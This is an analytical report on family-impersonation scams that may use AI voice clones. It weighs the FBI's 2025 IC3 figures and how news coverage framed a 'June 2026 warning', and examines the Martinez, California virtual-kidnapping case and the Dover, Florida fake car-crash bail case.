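# Scams that use AI to impersonate family members: the FBI's June 2026 warning, the reported cases and the advice

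## What the FBI warned about in June 2026

In family impersonation fraud, a criminal persuades someone that a relative is in sudden trouble, usually a kidnapping, an arrest or an accident, and needs money at once. Criminals committed this fraud by telephone long before computers could imitate voices, and it can still succeed with only an actor on the line. AI software can now also produce speech that sounds like the relative, or a photo or video that seems to show them.

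In June 2026, several news outlets reported that the FBI was warning the public about scams that use AI to impersonate family members. They cited $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025. That figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly summary from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects victims' reports of online crime. The FBI had published the report in April, and most of the $893 million was lost to investment fraud, not to people posing as relatives. It is not immediately clear what the bureau said about family impersonation, or when.

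### How the scam works

The scam is usually an unexpected phone call, sometimes from an unfamiliar number and sometimes from what appears to be the relative's own. Criminals fake the relative's number through caller ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from a different number. If a mother has her daughter's number saved, a spoofed call can show the daughter's name on the screen.

Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress*, a story of 2 June 2026, describes a typical call as opening with what sounds like a frantic loved one who claims to have been kidnapped, arrested or caught in some other emergency. The voice may be a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that AI makes to sound like a particular person, using a recording of that person. According to Click2Houston, scammers need a few seconds of audio, which they can take from a video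 on social media. But a parent who hears a sobbing daughter can't tell from the sound alone that AI produced it, because an accomplice can also cry into a phone, and a frightened parent may well mistake that voice for their child's. In most of the reported cases, it is similarly uncertain whether the voice was cloned.

The supposed relative seldom stays on the line for long. A second person takes over, claiming to be the kidnapper or, if the story is an arrest, a lawyer or police officer. In some calls the stranger speaks first and then puts the "relative" on, as happened to Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian whose case appears in The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026). Either way, the stranger does most of the talking, so the criminals don't have to keep up an imitation while the victim asks questions.

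The stranger also orders the victim to stay on the line, tell nobody and pay quickly. To keep the victim quiet, a caller posing as a kidnapper threatens to hurt the hostage, while one posing as a lawyer may claim that a judge has forbidden anyone to discuss the case. Both are trying to stop the victim from calling the relative's own phone, which would usually expose the fraud. A victim who is afraid to hang up and believes there are only minutes left is unlikely to make that call.

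Finally, the scammer asks for payment by a method that is hard to reverse. Click2Houston lists wire transfers, the payment app Venmo, gift cards and cryptocurrency. Some criminals prefer cash. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026), a notice about a different fraud, lists grandparent scams among the schemes in which a courier meets the victim in person to collect the money.

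A distress scam is a fraud in which the caller poses as a relative in an emergency who needs money, or as someone speaking for that relative. It is called a "grandparent scam" when the target is a grandparent. In a virtual kidnapping, criminals demand a ransom for someone who has not been kidnapped. They may offer a "proof of life", which is a recording, photo or video presented as evidence that they hold the person and that the person is alive.

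### The April report

IC3 counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses in 2025. The FBI released IC3's 2025 report on 6 April 2026, according to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, and for the first time gave AI its own chapter. That chapter records 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893,346,472, or about 2% of the year's complaints and 4% of its losses. A complaint counts as AI-related if it reports AI-related information, whether or not investigators confirmed the use of AI.

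The FBI emphasized its new category of AI-related complaints from the start. Its announcement, reprinted by HCC as *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, listed AI-related complaints with cryptocurrency complaints as "among the costliest". A day after the release, the California television station KTVU focused on the AI total in *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It reported the FBI's explanation that scammers use AI to make voice clones and fake videos of public figures or loved ones. So two months before the June headlines, the news had already reported that scammers might fake a relative.

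This was the FBI's first count of the AI category, so there are no earlier figures to compare it with. The FBI's tables for complainants aged 60 and over mark the category as not captured in 2023 and 2024. Many people who work on fraud think the $893 million is part of a steep rise, and it may be, but a single year's figure can't show that.

The chapter covers families only briefly, in a paragraph on romance scams. There the FBI describes distress scams as a use of voice cloning to mimic a loved one in distress, and puts victims' claimed losses at over $5 million. It adds that the scam is "evolving to mimic other family members or close friends" in other kinds of emergency. This is the closest the report comes to a new warning about families, because it means scammers may now imitate a sister or a friend as well as a grandchild. The FBI gives no example of this and doesn't say how often it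 happens.

The FBI also makes a fairly modest claim about how much AI has changed. It says that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, but that widely available AI tools now make convincing fakes easier to produce and harder to detect.

### From the report to the June headlines

Even Schneier (2026), who writes a widely read security blog, did not see the report until a few weeks after it came out, as he noted in his late-May post *FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report*.

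Around that time the Wall Street Journal quoted Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, on AI fraud. His remarks became closely associated with the "June warning", but they probably date from May. The evidence for this is indirect. On 29 May a reader commenting under Schneier's post quoted Jake Braun, a cyber policy specialist at the University of Chicago, predicting that the number of AI complaints would never again be so low. The Independent credits that quote to the Journal. If Machtinger spoke for the same article, which seems likely, his remarks were published before June.

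Other outlets repeated two of Machtinger's remarks. Machtinger said that fraudulent messages made with AI can seem "very official and very legitimate" even to people with a lot of training, and urged victims to report what had happened because a report could help them and keep others from falling for something similar. Neither remark mentions relatives or voices, and "official" describes a forged message from a bank or a government agency much better than a daughter crying on the phone. But Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026), a security company's blog post of 8 June, puts the first remark straight after a paragraph on voice cloning and kidnapping calls, so it reads like a comment on them. The post cites no new FBI notice.

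The family angle came mainly from Del Mastro, who had described the call on television. Click2Houston reported that story on 2 June under a headline saying the FBI was warning of voice cloning, but the article names no FBI document or official. It attributes two points to the bureau: that AI scams are growing more sophisticated and harder to detect, and that Americans lost more than $893 million to them in a year. The dollar figure and the point about detection are both in the April report. Because the article discusses no fraud other than voice cloning, a reader could easily think the whole $893 million went to callers with cloned voices.

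On 7 June, The Independent covered the annual figures and the cases of Machtinger, Braun and Del Mastro, and discussed fake celebrities and fake government agents at length. Because the article covers several kinds of scam, the dollar figure is less misleading there than in the Houston story. But the article says criminals stole nearly $900 million in scams that incorporated AI, which is a stronger claim than the FBI's, since the FBI counted complaints that mention AI.

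Keith Custer, an FBI supervisory special agent in Baltimore, also discussed the report. He told the local television station WMAR that total losses had doubled in three years, from $10 billion to $20 billion. He attributed the increase to organised criminal groups that now use AI, but said some of it may reflect new reporting. He too was talking about fraud in general.

### The search for a June announcement

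Some coverage called the warning a public service announcement, a type of notice that IC3 posts on its website to describe specific scams. Each announcement has a number that includes its date, so I-061526-PSA is the announcement of 15 June 2026.

Searches turned up no FBI announcement from June 2026 about the impersonation of relatives, but they did turn up two on other subjects. The FBI's notice of 15 June is about cash couriers and mentions grandparent scams in passing. On 18 June the FBI published *Cyber Criminals Redirecting Users to Fraudulent Websites with Malicious Traffic Distribution Systems* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Actors Spoofing FIFA Websites in Advance of the 2026 World Cup* (2026) came out on 27 May, just before the headlines began.

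The FBI may have made a June announcement that searches miss, but a notice of 20 July 2026 gives a slight reason to doubt it. In that notice, the FBI warned about criminals who pose as its own staff, and added that scammers can use AI-generated voices to pass as someone the victim knows. It said a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". The notice ends with a list of earlier publications on similar scams, and none of the titles is about relatives in particular. This is weak evidence, because the list is short and also leaves out a 2025 notice on virtual kidnapping.

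The Postal Inspection Service, another federal agency, offered advice on imposter scams for World Elder Abuse Awareness Day on June 15. According to the USPS employee news site, its examples included grandparent scams in which a criminal uses faked pictures and a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild or another family member. This advice is closer to the warning in the headlines than anything the FBI is known to have issued that month.

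The "June 2026 warning" consisted of the April report, the Machtinger interview and the FBI's standing advice to pause and verify before paying, which reporters combined with one frightening case. This limits what readers can conclude from the warning, because the FBI had announced no new investigation or count of cloned-voice calls, and the complaints behind the dollar figure were all from the previous year.

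The FBI had addressed the subject before. On 3 December 2024, IC3 published *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*. On 5 December 2025, it published a notice about virtual kidnappers who use altered proof-of-life material to demand ransom. The AI chapter of the FBI's April report links to both.

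## How much of the $893 million came from family impersonation

Family impersonation probably accounted for less than 1% of the $893 million. The FBI's April report lists over $5 million in losses from distress scams, about 0.6% of the total, while investment fraud accounts for $632 million, about 71%. The $5 million figure is uncertain, though, because it depends on what victims believed had happened to them and excludes those who never filed a complaint.

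### What counts as an AI-related complaint

IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type, such as investment fraud or extortion. A complaint can also have a descriptor, a tag for the tool or medium used in the crime. The FBI defines the "AI Related" tag to mean that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and fill in details such as the crime type and an adjusted loss. The FBI doesn't describe any step where someone examines a recording or looks for AI software.

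This can easily produce an overcount. Suppose a grandfather pays bail for a sobbing young woman he thinks is his granddaughter. He then finds out that his granddaughter was at home the whole time, reads about voice clones, and writes in his complaint that the scammers must have used AI. His complaint fits the definition even if the young woman was an accomplice who used no software.

The investment figure may have a similar problem. Ben Winters, who directs AI and privacy work at the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, told the Senate Committee on Aging in written testimony that some fraudsters use AI only as a sales pitch, promising that it will trade cryptocurrency on the investor's behalf (Winters, 2026, *The AI Deception Machine*). A victim who repeats that pitch in a complaint has mentioned AI, although the criminals may not have used any. If many investment complaints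 are like this, the true total for AI fraud is smaller than $893 million and the family share of it is somewhat larger than 0.6%.

The count can also be too low. A victim who never suspects AI won't mention it, and better fakes raise less suspicion. The FBI makes this argument about investment fraud, where overall losses exceeded $8 billion and complaints that mention AI accounted for $632 million. It concludes that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters had used no AI.

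I expect this kind of undercount to be smaller for family impersonation, if only because victims are more likely to realize that AI was involved. Someone who loses money on a fake trading site may never learn who wrote the messages, or whether AI did. But a mother who reaches her real daughter knows that the voice on the phone was someone else's, and after years of news stories about voice cloning, she is likely to suspect AI.

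### Where family impersonation sits in the tables

The FBI breaks the AI-related complaints down by crime type. The rows below show the categories with the largest losses and those that could include family impersonation calls.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Losses | Share of AI losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% |
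| Tech/customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% |
| Confidence/romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% |
| All other listed types | 5,781 | $87.8 million | 9.8% |
| In the total but under no listed type | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 10.6% |

Distress scams belong to the FBI's confidence/romance category, which covers fraud against someone who believes they are in a relationship, whether "family, friendly, or romantic". The FBI names the grandparent scheme as an example. But the category also includes scams by fake online lovers, so its $19.0 million is far too high as an estimate of losses to family impersonation.

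Virtual kidnappings are harder to categorize because they fit two of the FBI's definitions. A ransom call fits well under extortion, which the FBI defines as taking money through intimidation, including threats of physical harm. It also fits under confidence/romance, which covers any scheme that plays on the victim's "heartstrings". The FBI doesn't say which category it uses for these calls. Either way, the AI-related extortion complaints involve little money, about $1,700 each on average. Many of them probably concern sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. In 2025, IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion and 89,129 extortion complaints of all kinds.

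If the caller in a fake-arrest scam poses as a police officer, an analyst might reasonably put the complaint in a third category, government impersonation. Each complaint has only one crime type, so it would then not be counted under confidence/romance.

These categories give a rough upper limit for the family share. Even if all AI-related losses under confidence/romance, extortion and government impersonation had come from calls about relatives, that share would be $29.0 million, or 3.3% of the $893 million.

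The "over $5 million" figure is also ambiguous, because the FBI doesn't say whether it covers only distress scams that used AI or every distress scam reported to IC3. Its position in the AI chapter, right after a sentence about voice cloning, suggests the first. But the FBI says only that victims claimed to have lost this amount "to distress scams", while it describes the $19 million for the whole category as having "a likely AI-nexus". If the $5 million covers every distress scam, the AI-related part is even smaller. The FBI doesn't give the number of distress complaints, so the average loss can't be calculated.

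### The missing complaints

The listed crime types add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves out 40% of the AI-related complaints and 11% of the losses. The gap is odd because the FBI says a descriptor becomes available only after someone selects a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should have a crime type.

The FBI notes in Appendix C, which explains its data, that figures can change as investigations proceed and that some people file twice, but it gives no reason for the gap. There is a similar gap in the figures for all complaints, not just those involving AI. The crime types in the main table cover 768,452 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints.

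The $94.8 million missing from the FBI's AI tables may be mostly cryptocurrency losses. In its cryptocurrency chapter, the FBI counts 8,712 complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $741.6 million. In its AI chapter, it counts 7,623 such complaints, with losses of $658.7 million. The difference in losses, $82.9 million, is close to the missing amount. That explanation is a guess, but it would make family calls an unlikely source of the missing money. If all of it came from such calls, the ceiling would rise from 3.3% to about 14%.

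### Losses among people over 60

People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints (14%) and lost $352 million (39% of the total). That loss covers all of their AI-related complaints, not only those about family impersonation. AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, gives the figure directly after a sentence that mentions voice cloning in "family in distress" calls, so readers could take it to mean that grandparents lost hundreds of millions of dollars to scammers who cloned their grandchildren's voices.

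The FBI doesn't divide older people's AI-related losses by crime type, so its report doesn't show how much came from any one scam. The size of the losses points towards investment fraud. Older complainants lost an average of about $112,000 each in AI-related cases, compared with averages across all ages of about $145,000 for AI-related investment and $30,000 for AI-related confidence/romance complaints. Even if people over 60 had suffered the entire $5 million in distress losses, that would be only 1.4% of their $352 million in AI-related losses.

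### The Federal Trade Commission's count

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database of fraud reports that, unlike IC3's, has a category for people who pose as family or friends. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) records 37,340 such reports in 2022, 33,759 in 2023 and 34,377 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 4% of that year's 845,806 imposter scam reports.

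These reports are unverified, and the category doesn't separate cases that involved AI, so it can't show how many callers used cloned voices. Reports fell by 8% over two years in which cloning tools were spreading, which is evidence against cloning having caused a surge in family impersonation, at least up to 2024. Criminals could still have switched from actors to cloning software without making more calls.

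The data book has no loss figure for the category, but the FTC's December 2025 report to Congress suggests a rough upper limit for older people (FTC, 2025). It charts the ten types of fraud that cost people over 60 the most in 2024, the smallest of which was job scams, at $33 million. Family and friend impersonation isn't on the chart, so older people presumably reported losing less than $33 million to it, with or without AI, out of nearly $2.4 billion in all. Family and friend impersonation ranked ninth by number of loss reports across all ages.

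For 2025, the FTC has published only broader figures. In a May alert, the FTC (2026) counted more than 1 million reports of imposter scams, with losses of $3.5 billion. In a June press release, the FTC (2026) attributed nearly $1 billion of that to criminals posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government agencies. The remaining $1.6 billion or so can't all be attributed to fake relatives, because the FTC also counts romance and tech support scams as imposter scams. Winters mentions grandparent scams and the $3.5 billion in the same paragraph of his testimony, which makes these scams look like a larger share of the losses than anyone has shown.

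### How much goes unreported

All these figures leave out victims who did not report to any agency. Winters told the Senate committee that the true cost of online scams is between 7 and 25 times the reported amount, and gave an estimate of $148.2 billion for 2025.

The numbers come from his own organization, the Consumer Federation of America. The July update of its report *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies IC3's losses by 7.1. The multiplier comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which about 14% of fraud victims said they had reported the crime to the authorities. If one victim in seven reports, the true number is about seven times the reported one. The upper end, 20 to 25 times, comes from studies that found reporting rates of 4 or 5%.

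Other estimates of the reporting rate are quite different. The March edition of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam contacted law enforcement, which would imply a multiplier of about 4. It also cites an estimate by a former head of IC3 that 10 to 12% of victims complain to the center.

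A bigger problem is that the surveys count victims, while the estimate is in dollars. The group acknowledges that large losses may be more likely to be reported to the authorities, but it still applies the 14% to dollar losses and calls the result a floor.

The FTC has tested how much this assumption matters. It used a study that matched customer records from nine fraud cases against the complaints database. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the typical loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was higher. Scaling up 2024's reported losses at those rates gives an estimate of $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size make up 93% of the reported money. When the FTC assumed instead that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it, the estimate dropped to $31.3 billion. That is about 2.5 times the reported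 amount, so the multiplier could be lower than 7.1.

The Consumer Federation of America also applies its multiplier to the $893 million and gets $6.3 billion. The method fits this figure less well, because the 2017 survey measured only whether victims reported fraud, while a complaint enters the AI count only if the victim also mentions AI. The group's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is also wrong to say that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", because the FBI's overall total already includes the AI-related losses.

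Multiplying the $5 million in distress losses by 2.5 to 25 gives a range of about $12 million to $125 million. Distress scams would still make up 0.6% of AI-related losses, because the same multiplier applies to both figures. That share would change only if victims of distress scams report more or less often than other victims, which none of these studies measured. Some grandparents may stay quiet out of shame, and a parent who believes a child has been kidnapped may well call the local police and never file a complaint with IC3.

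## The fake kidnapping call in Martinez, California, May 2026

On Thursday 14 May 2026, a man called Deborah Del Mastro at home in Martinez, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and told her he was holding her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. Over the next five and a half hours, Del Mastro and her husband, Paul, wired $5,400 to Mexico. Sarah was at work and knew nothing about it.

In June, reporters paired this case with the FBI's figures. The headline of Moneywise's *A mom sent $5,400 to scammers who cloned her daughter's voice* gives both her loss and the $893 million, although a loss from May 2026 can't be part of that total.

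The fullest account is Del Mastro's (2026) *The Worst Day of My Life*, which she wrote for a Senate Aging Committee hearing on 29 July. It goes through the day shop by shop and includes details that reporters left out or got wrong. Moneywise, for example, reported that she wired the money from ATMs, but she used money-transfer services in shops. Her account is still one person's memory of a terrifying day, and nobody has published a recording to check it against.

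### The first minutes

The phone rang at 10:22, while the couple were at breakfast. The number had a local area code and no name attached. A man asked who was speaking, and Del Mastro asked him the same question. He said he had her daughter there and asked whether she had panic attacks. Then he put on a woman who was crying, panicking and saying sorry to her mother. Del Mastro writes, "IT WAS HER VOICE."

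The question about panic attacks probably helped the caller whether or not he knew anything about Sarah. It would lead a mother to expect a breathless, broken voice, so she would be less likely to notice if the voice was slightly wrong. It was also a safe question to ask a stranger, because if the daughter had no history of panic attacks, having one now would only show how frightened she was. Y100.7's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) treats the question as a sign that the scammer was exploiting Del Mastro's familiarity with her daughter's attacks. That would suggest he had researched the family, but he could also have guessed.

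The man came back on the line and said that he had ten pounds of cocaine in his trunk, that Sarah had seen a drug deal, and that his boss in a Mexican cartel had told him to take her. He wanted $20,000. The story gave a reason for kidnapping an ordinary woman. It also let him blame his boss, so he could threaten to have Sarah killed or sold and still claim to be doing the family a favor because they had been respectful.

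The caller told Del Mastro to bring a phone charger, saying she would never see Sarah again if they lost contact. According to *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI* (Quigley, 2026), the first news report of the case, he also asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her to get dressed, leave and not speak. She mouthed "she's been kidnapped!" to Paul and left the house without him.

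### Four payments

The caller soon lowered his demand from $20,000 to whatever the couple could raise, then asked for $2,500. Del Mastro said she had only $2,000. She sent that by MoneyGram from the Walmart in Martinez and then texted him a photo of the receipt.

He replied that there was a problem with the transfer and that Del Mastro would have to send it again. When she said she didn't have the money, he told her it was an error and she would get the second payment back. He was demanding another $2,000 but made it sound like a clerical mix-up, and a frightened person who has just used an unfamiliar transfer service might well believe she did it wrong. Del Mastro couldn't pay, so he went back to demanding the $500 still missing from the original $2,500. She had that much in another bank account, and after failing to send it from a Safeway supermarket, she succeeded at a Walgreens pharmacy.

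By then Paul had come to pick her up, because she had locked her keys in the car at Walmart. He sent the caller another $1,700 from his accounts, bringing the total to $4,200. Del Mastro doesn't say what reason the caller gave for this payment.

After the $1,700 payment, about four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, no longer sobbing. It said, very sadly, "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you." A second man, whom Del Mastro calls "the enforcer", then came on the line and threatened the family with harm unless they found more money. The couple believed they were already on their way to collect Sarah. The new demand was for $2,000, which they didn't have, so the caller lowered it to $1,200. Paul sent it, bringing the total to $5,400, or 27% of the first demand.

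The criminals seem to have learned how much money the couple had through the bargaining. Each time Del Mastro said an amount was too high, she also gave them a rough idea of what she could pay. The recipients could collect the cash in Mexico almost at once, in some cases within ten minutes, so there was no time to cancel a transfer.

### Why nobody rang Sarah

A call to Sarah at any point would have ended the fraud. When her mother finally called, Sarah answered quietly because she was at work.

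The caller protected himself against this mainly by keeping Del Mastro talking on the phone she would have used to call Sarah. If she went silent, he asked where she was and what was going on. In the shops, he told her to say nothing to anyone and to leave the phone on so that he could hear. This cut her off from the people most likely to doubt the story, and she spoke about it only to Paul. A shop assistant or a friend who learned why she was sending cash to Mexico might have told her to try her daughter's number.

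Even with the line open, Del Mastro texted photos of receipts, and she managed to reach Paul when she locked herself out of the car, though she doesn't say how she did this with the caller listening. For part of the morning Paul was at home with a phone, out of the caller's hearing, but he had only his wife's mouthed words to go on. She writes that he could tell it was serious but not what was happening. Later, in the car, either of them could perhaps have texted Sarah without the caller hearing.

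Believing the story more likely stopped them from calling their daughter. "I didn't question it at all," Del Mastro told Quigley. Parents who are sure that a cartel is holding their daughter have no obvious reason to call her, since they would expect the kidnappers to have her phone. They may also fear that calling could get her hurt, and the caller's threats encouraged that fear.

The errands also left the couple little time to think. The caller kept them driving between Martinez and nearby Pittsburg, promising to drop Sarah at the Safeway in Martinez, then at the Walmart in Pittsburg, then at a Lucky supermarket in Martinez, and then at the Walmart again. Each promise gave them a reason to think that the ordeal was nearly over.

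Once the caller had the last $1,200, he said that he had released Sarah at the front entrance of the Walmart and that Del Mastro should call her. Del Mastro ran to the entrance, found nobody there, and called Sarah.

### The evidence for a voice clone

The claim that the call used AI rests almost entirely on Del Mastro's certainty about the voice, which has never wavered. In July she told the senators "now I know her voice", according to WZMQ 19's *Senators warn of scammers using AI to exploit people older Americans*. In October she told a podcast interviewer that it was "absolutely her voice", as Y100.7 reported. She is a Navy veteran who describes herself as usually very good in a crisis, and there is no reason to doubt that she is honestly reporting what she heard.

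She heard the voice only twice, and the words she remembers would take a few seconds to say. Her accounts also differ slightly. She told Quigley that the first clip included "I love you, mom" before the caller cut it off, but in her testimony those words come only in the second clip. Small inconsistencies like this are normal and don't make her account less credible, but her memory is the only record of the audio.

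Any frightened daughter might say the words reported from the call. The voice doesn't give a name, mention anything particular to the family or answer a question in any of the versions. Del Mastro writes that the caller "had me talk with Sarah again", which sounds like a conversation, but the only words she reports from the voice are the apology and "I love you". It's also unclear whether the criminals played a recording or had someone speaking live. Del Mastro writes that the man put her daughter on the phone, while reporters described a recording. NBC Palm Springs (2026), for example, wrote that the scammers played "an audio clip" of a woman crying.

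Quigley, reporting for ABC's San Francisco station on 24 May, stated as fact that the scammers had used AI but gave no evidence. The expert in that story, Erin West, founded Operation Shamrock, which campaigns against the scam industry. She is quoted on what criminals can do with cloning software, not on any test of this call.

ABC's national news site was more cautious two days later. Its headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (Leib, 2026), rightly calls the use of AI "suspected", but a photo caption in the same article calls the crime an "AI-generated kidnap scam". By 2 June, WSLS's *Consumer Reports AI voice cloning scams on the rise* (2026) was stating as fact that scammers used AI to mimic the daughter. The Senate committee's witness list billed Del Mastro as "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam". Retirement Living was one of the few outlets to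 hedge after the hearing, writing that scammers had "apparently" cloned the voice.

Two databases of AI incidents also list the case, so researchers may later count it. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* (2026) has an AI-written summary that presents the cloning as established, and the explanation beneath it calls the incident a "clear case" of harm from an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* (2026) says only that scammers "reportedly" used AI. It relies on a single news report, Quigley's, and gives the date of that report as the date of the crime.

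Many accounts of the case attribute the voice to AI, but they aren't independent of one another. Those that name a source cite either Quigley's story or Del Mastro herself. None mentions a recording of the call, a forensic test or a police finding about the voice, and Del Mastro doesn't say that she recorded anything.

### What a mother's recognition proves

The rival explanation is that Del Mastro heard an accomplice, or a stock recording of a woman crying, and was too terrified to notice that the voice was a stranger's. Parents have mistaken strangers for their own children on other calls like this one.

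In AARP's 2020 podcast episode *Virtual Kidnappings Part 1*, a mother named Kathie Gross describes answering the phone an hour after dropping off her daughter and hearing a panicked "Mom?" She says she "immediately heard my daughter's voice". *Virtual Kidnappings Part 2* confirms that the call was a virtual kidnapping. It came years before voice-cloning tools were as cheap and easy to use as they are now. Nobody has shown that the voice was an actor's, but that is much more likely than a clone, and Gross seems to have taken the voice for her daughter's after one word.

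Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother who received a similar call, was even more certain. She told Penley, a Fox News editor, that when her real daughter came on another phone, she didn't at first believe it was her, "because I was so sure of her voice with the kidnappers". News coverage generally presents the case as voice cloning, but Loud Tree Media's podcast about it, *Jen Destefano Gets a Phone Call*, left open whether she had heard a deepfake, a good actor or a prank, and noted that AI "may or may not have been used". Her certainty could show how convincing clones can be, or that a parent can mistake an actor for their child, so it can't settle the Martinez case.

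News reports are also subject to a selection effect. A parent who thinks "that's not my daughter" hangs up, loses nothing and rarely ends up on the news. Reporters interview the parents who were convinced, and those parents would say that they recognized the voice whatever had produced it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that 1,000 parents hear an actor and 2% are convinced, while 40 parents hear a good clone and half are convinced. Each group then includes 20 convinced parents, so a convinced parent is as likely to have heard an actor as a clone. Recognition can therefore be weak evidence of cloning even if clones are far more convincing than actors, depending on how many criminals still use actors.

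Experiments that measure how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker also can't show whether anyone cloned a voice for this call. They can show only that a clone could have fooled Del Mastro.

The second clip is probably the best evidence that the voice was cloned. Sobbing hides much of what makes a voice recognizable. The second clip was a sad, quiet sentence, which hides less, so an actor would have found it harder to pass as Sarah. But by then Del Mastro had believed for four hours that the criminals had her daughter, and she was hardly listening for mistakes.

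The best evidence against a clone is that the caller opened by asking "Who is this?" To use a clone of Sarah's voice, the criminals would have had to find a recording of her, work out who her mother was and get her mother's number, so the caller would have known whom he was calling. He may have been checking that he had the right person, but the question also fits a man dialing numbers in one area code until a woman with a daughter picks up. It would help to know whether he used Sarah's name before Del Mastro did, but none of the accounts makes that clear. No one has identified a recording of Sarah that the criminals could have copied.

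The case is best described as a virtual kidnapping in which the criminals may have used a voice clone. A clone would not have been difficult to make with the tools available in 2026, but the public evidence doesn't make it clearly more likely than an actor.

### What could still settle it

A recording of the call would help most. Analysts could compare the voice with Sarah's and look for traces of synthesis, although a few seconds of crying over a phone line might not be enough for a firm answer. If another victim had a recording of the same clip, used to impersonate a different family's daughter, that would all but rule out a clone of Sarah's voice.

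Failing that, the answer would have to come from evidence of what the criminals did, such as a confession, a seized computer or a voice-cloning company's records of an upload of Sarah's voice. The police do have leads, because Del Mastro had the number that called her, a second number to which she texted a receipt, and the name of a payee in Mexico. The caller may have spoofed the first number, but scammers can't normally receive texts at a number they don't control, so the second may be worth tracing. The payee's name could easily be false, or belong to someone the criminals paid to collect cash.

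Coverage up to October reports no arrest or recovery of the money. Del Mastro told her story again that month in an interview for Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), which notes that she had told the senators she was "completely traumatized". Y100.7 wrote the same day that Martinez police are investigating and that she doesn't expect to get the money back, but it may have repeated both points from Quigley's May report. The family now share their locations through their phones and, according to Y100.7, have agreed on code words.

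## The fake car-crash call in Dover, Florida, July 2025

Ten months before the Martinez call, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, a community near Tampa, paid $15,000 in cash to callers who told her that her daughter, April Monroe, had hit a pregnant woman with her car and needed bail. Monroe was actually at work. Like Del Mastro, Brightwell was sure she had heard her own child crying on the phone, but these callers did not claim to be holding her daughter hostage.

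The year before, Florida prosecutors had charged six people with using almost the same story on grandparents.

### The voice, the lawyer and the driver

Brightwell first told her story to the Tampa television station WFLA, whose report is archived in the AI Incident Database as *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025). Brightwell answered the phone and heard a young woman sobbing that she had been in a crash. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman, and that the police had taken her phone. A man then came on the line, claiming to be her attorney. He said she was in custody and that bail was $15,000 in cash.

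He asked Brightwell whether she could do that, and she answered, "Not really, but yes," according to The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. She and her husband had recently retired, and the money was their savings.

The "attorney" told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the cash was for, saying it could affect her daughter's credit. A mother's withdrawal from her own account has no effect on her adult daughter's credit. But the warning gave Brightwell a reason to mislead a bank clerk who might have recognized the scam, and it made her silence feel like a way to protect Monroe.

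Brightwell put the money in a box, as the man had told her to, and a driver came to the house for it. A second local interview, FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, calls the man a "public defender", a lawyer the state provides for people who can't afford one, and the driver a "legal courier". Brightwell told the station she felt sick as she watched the car pull away.

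Brightwell then received another call. The caller said that the unborn child had died, but that the family were "Christian people" and would not sue if she paid another $30,000. The Independent reports that this caller claimed to be a relative of the injured woman. Brightwell had just shown that she believed the story and could raise a large sum in a few hours, so she was probably a better prospect for the criminals than a stranger.

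### How the family found out

The second demand failed because Brightwell's grandson, who was with her, learned that his mother was safe. According to WFLA, he was on the phone with a family friend, who then called Brightwell with the real Monroe on the line. "I screamed," Brightwell said. On a fundraising page quoted by The Independent, Monroe wrote that her son understood it was a scam when she texted him on her lunch break. Both accounts can be true if the text came first and the friend's call then convinced Brightwell.

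Malwarebytes' *‘Car crash victim’ calls mother for help and $15K bail money* (2025) gives a third version, in which the grandson distrusted the story and decided to call his mother's number. The post cites no interview of its own, and Monroe wrote that he was in "just as much panic and worry" as his grandmother. In Monroe's account, the $30,000 was saved by a text she happened to send, not by the grandson's second opinion.

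Unlike the caller in Martinez, the callers in Dover hung up at least once, and a second person in the house had a phone. The callers relied on the claim that the police had Monroe's phone, which made calling it seem pointless.

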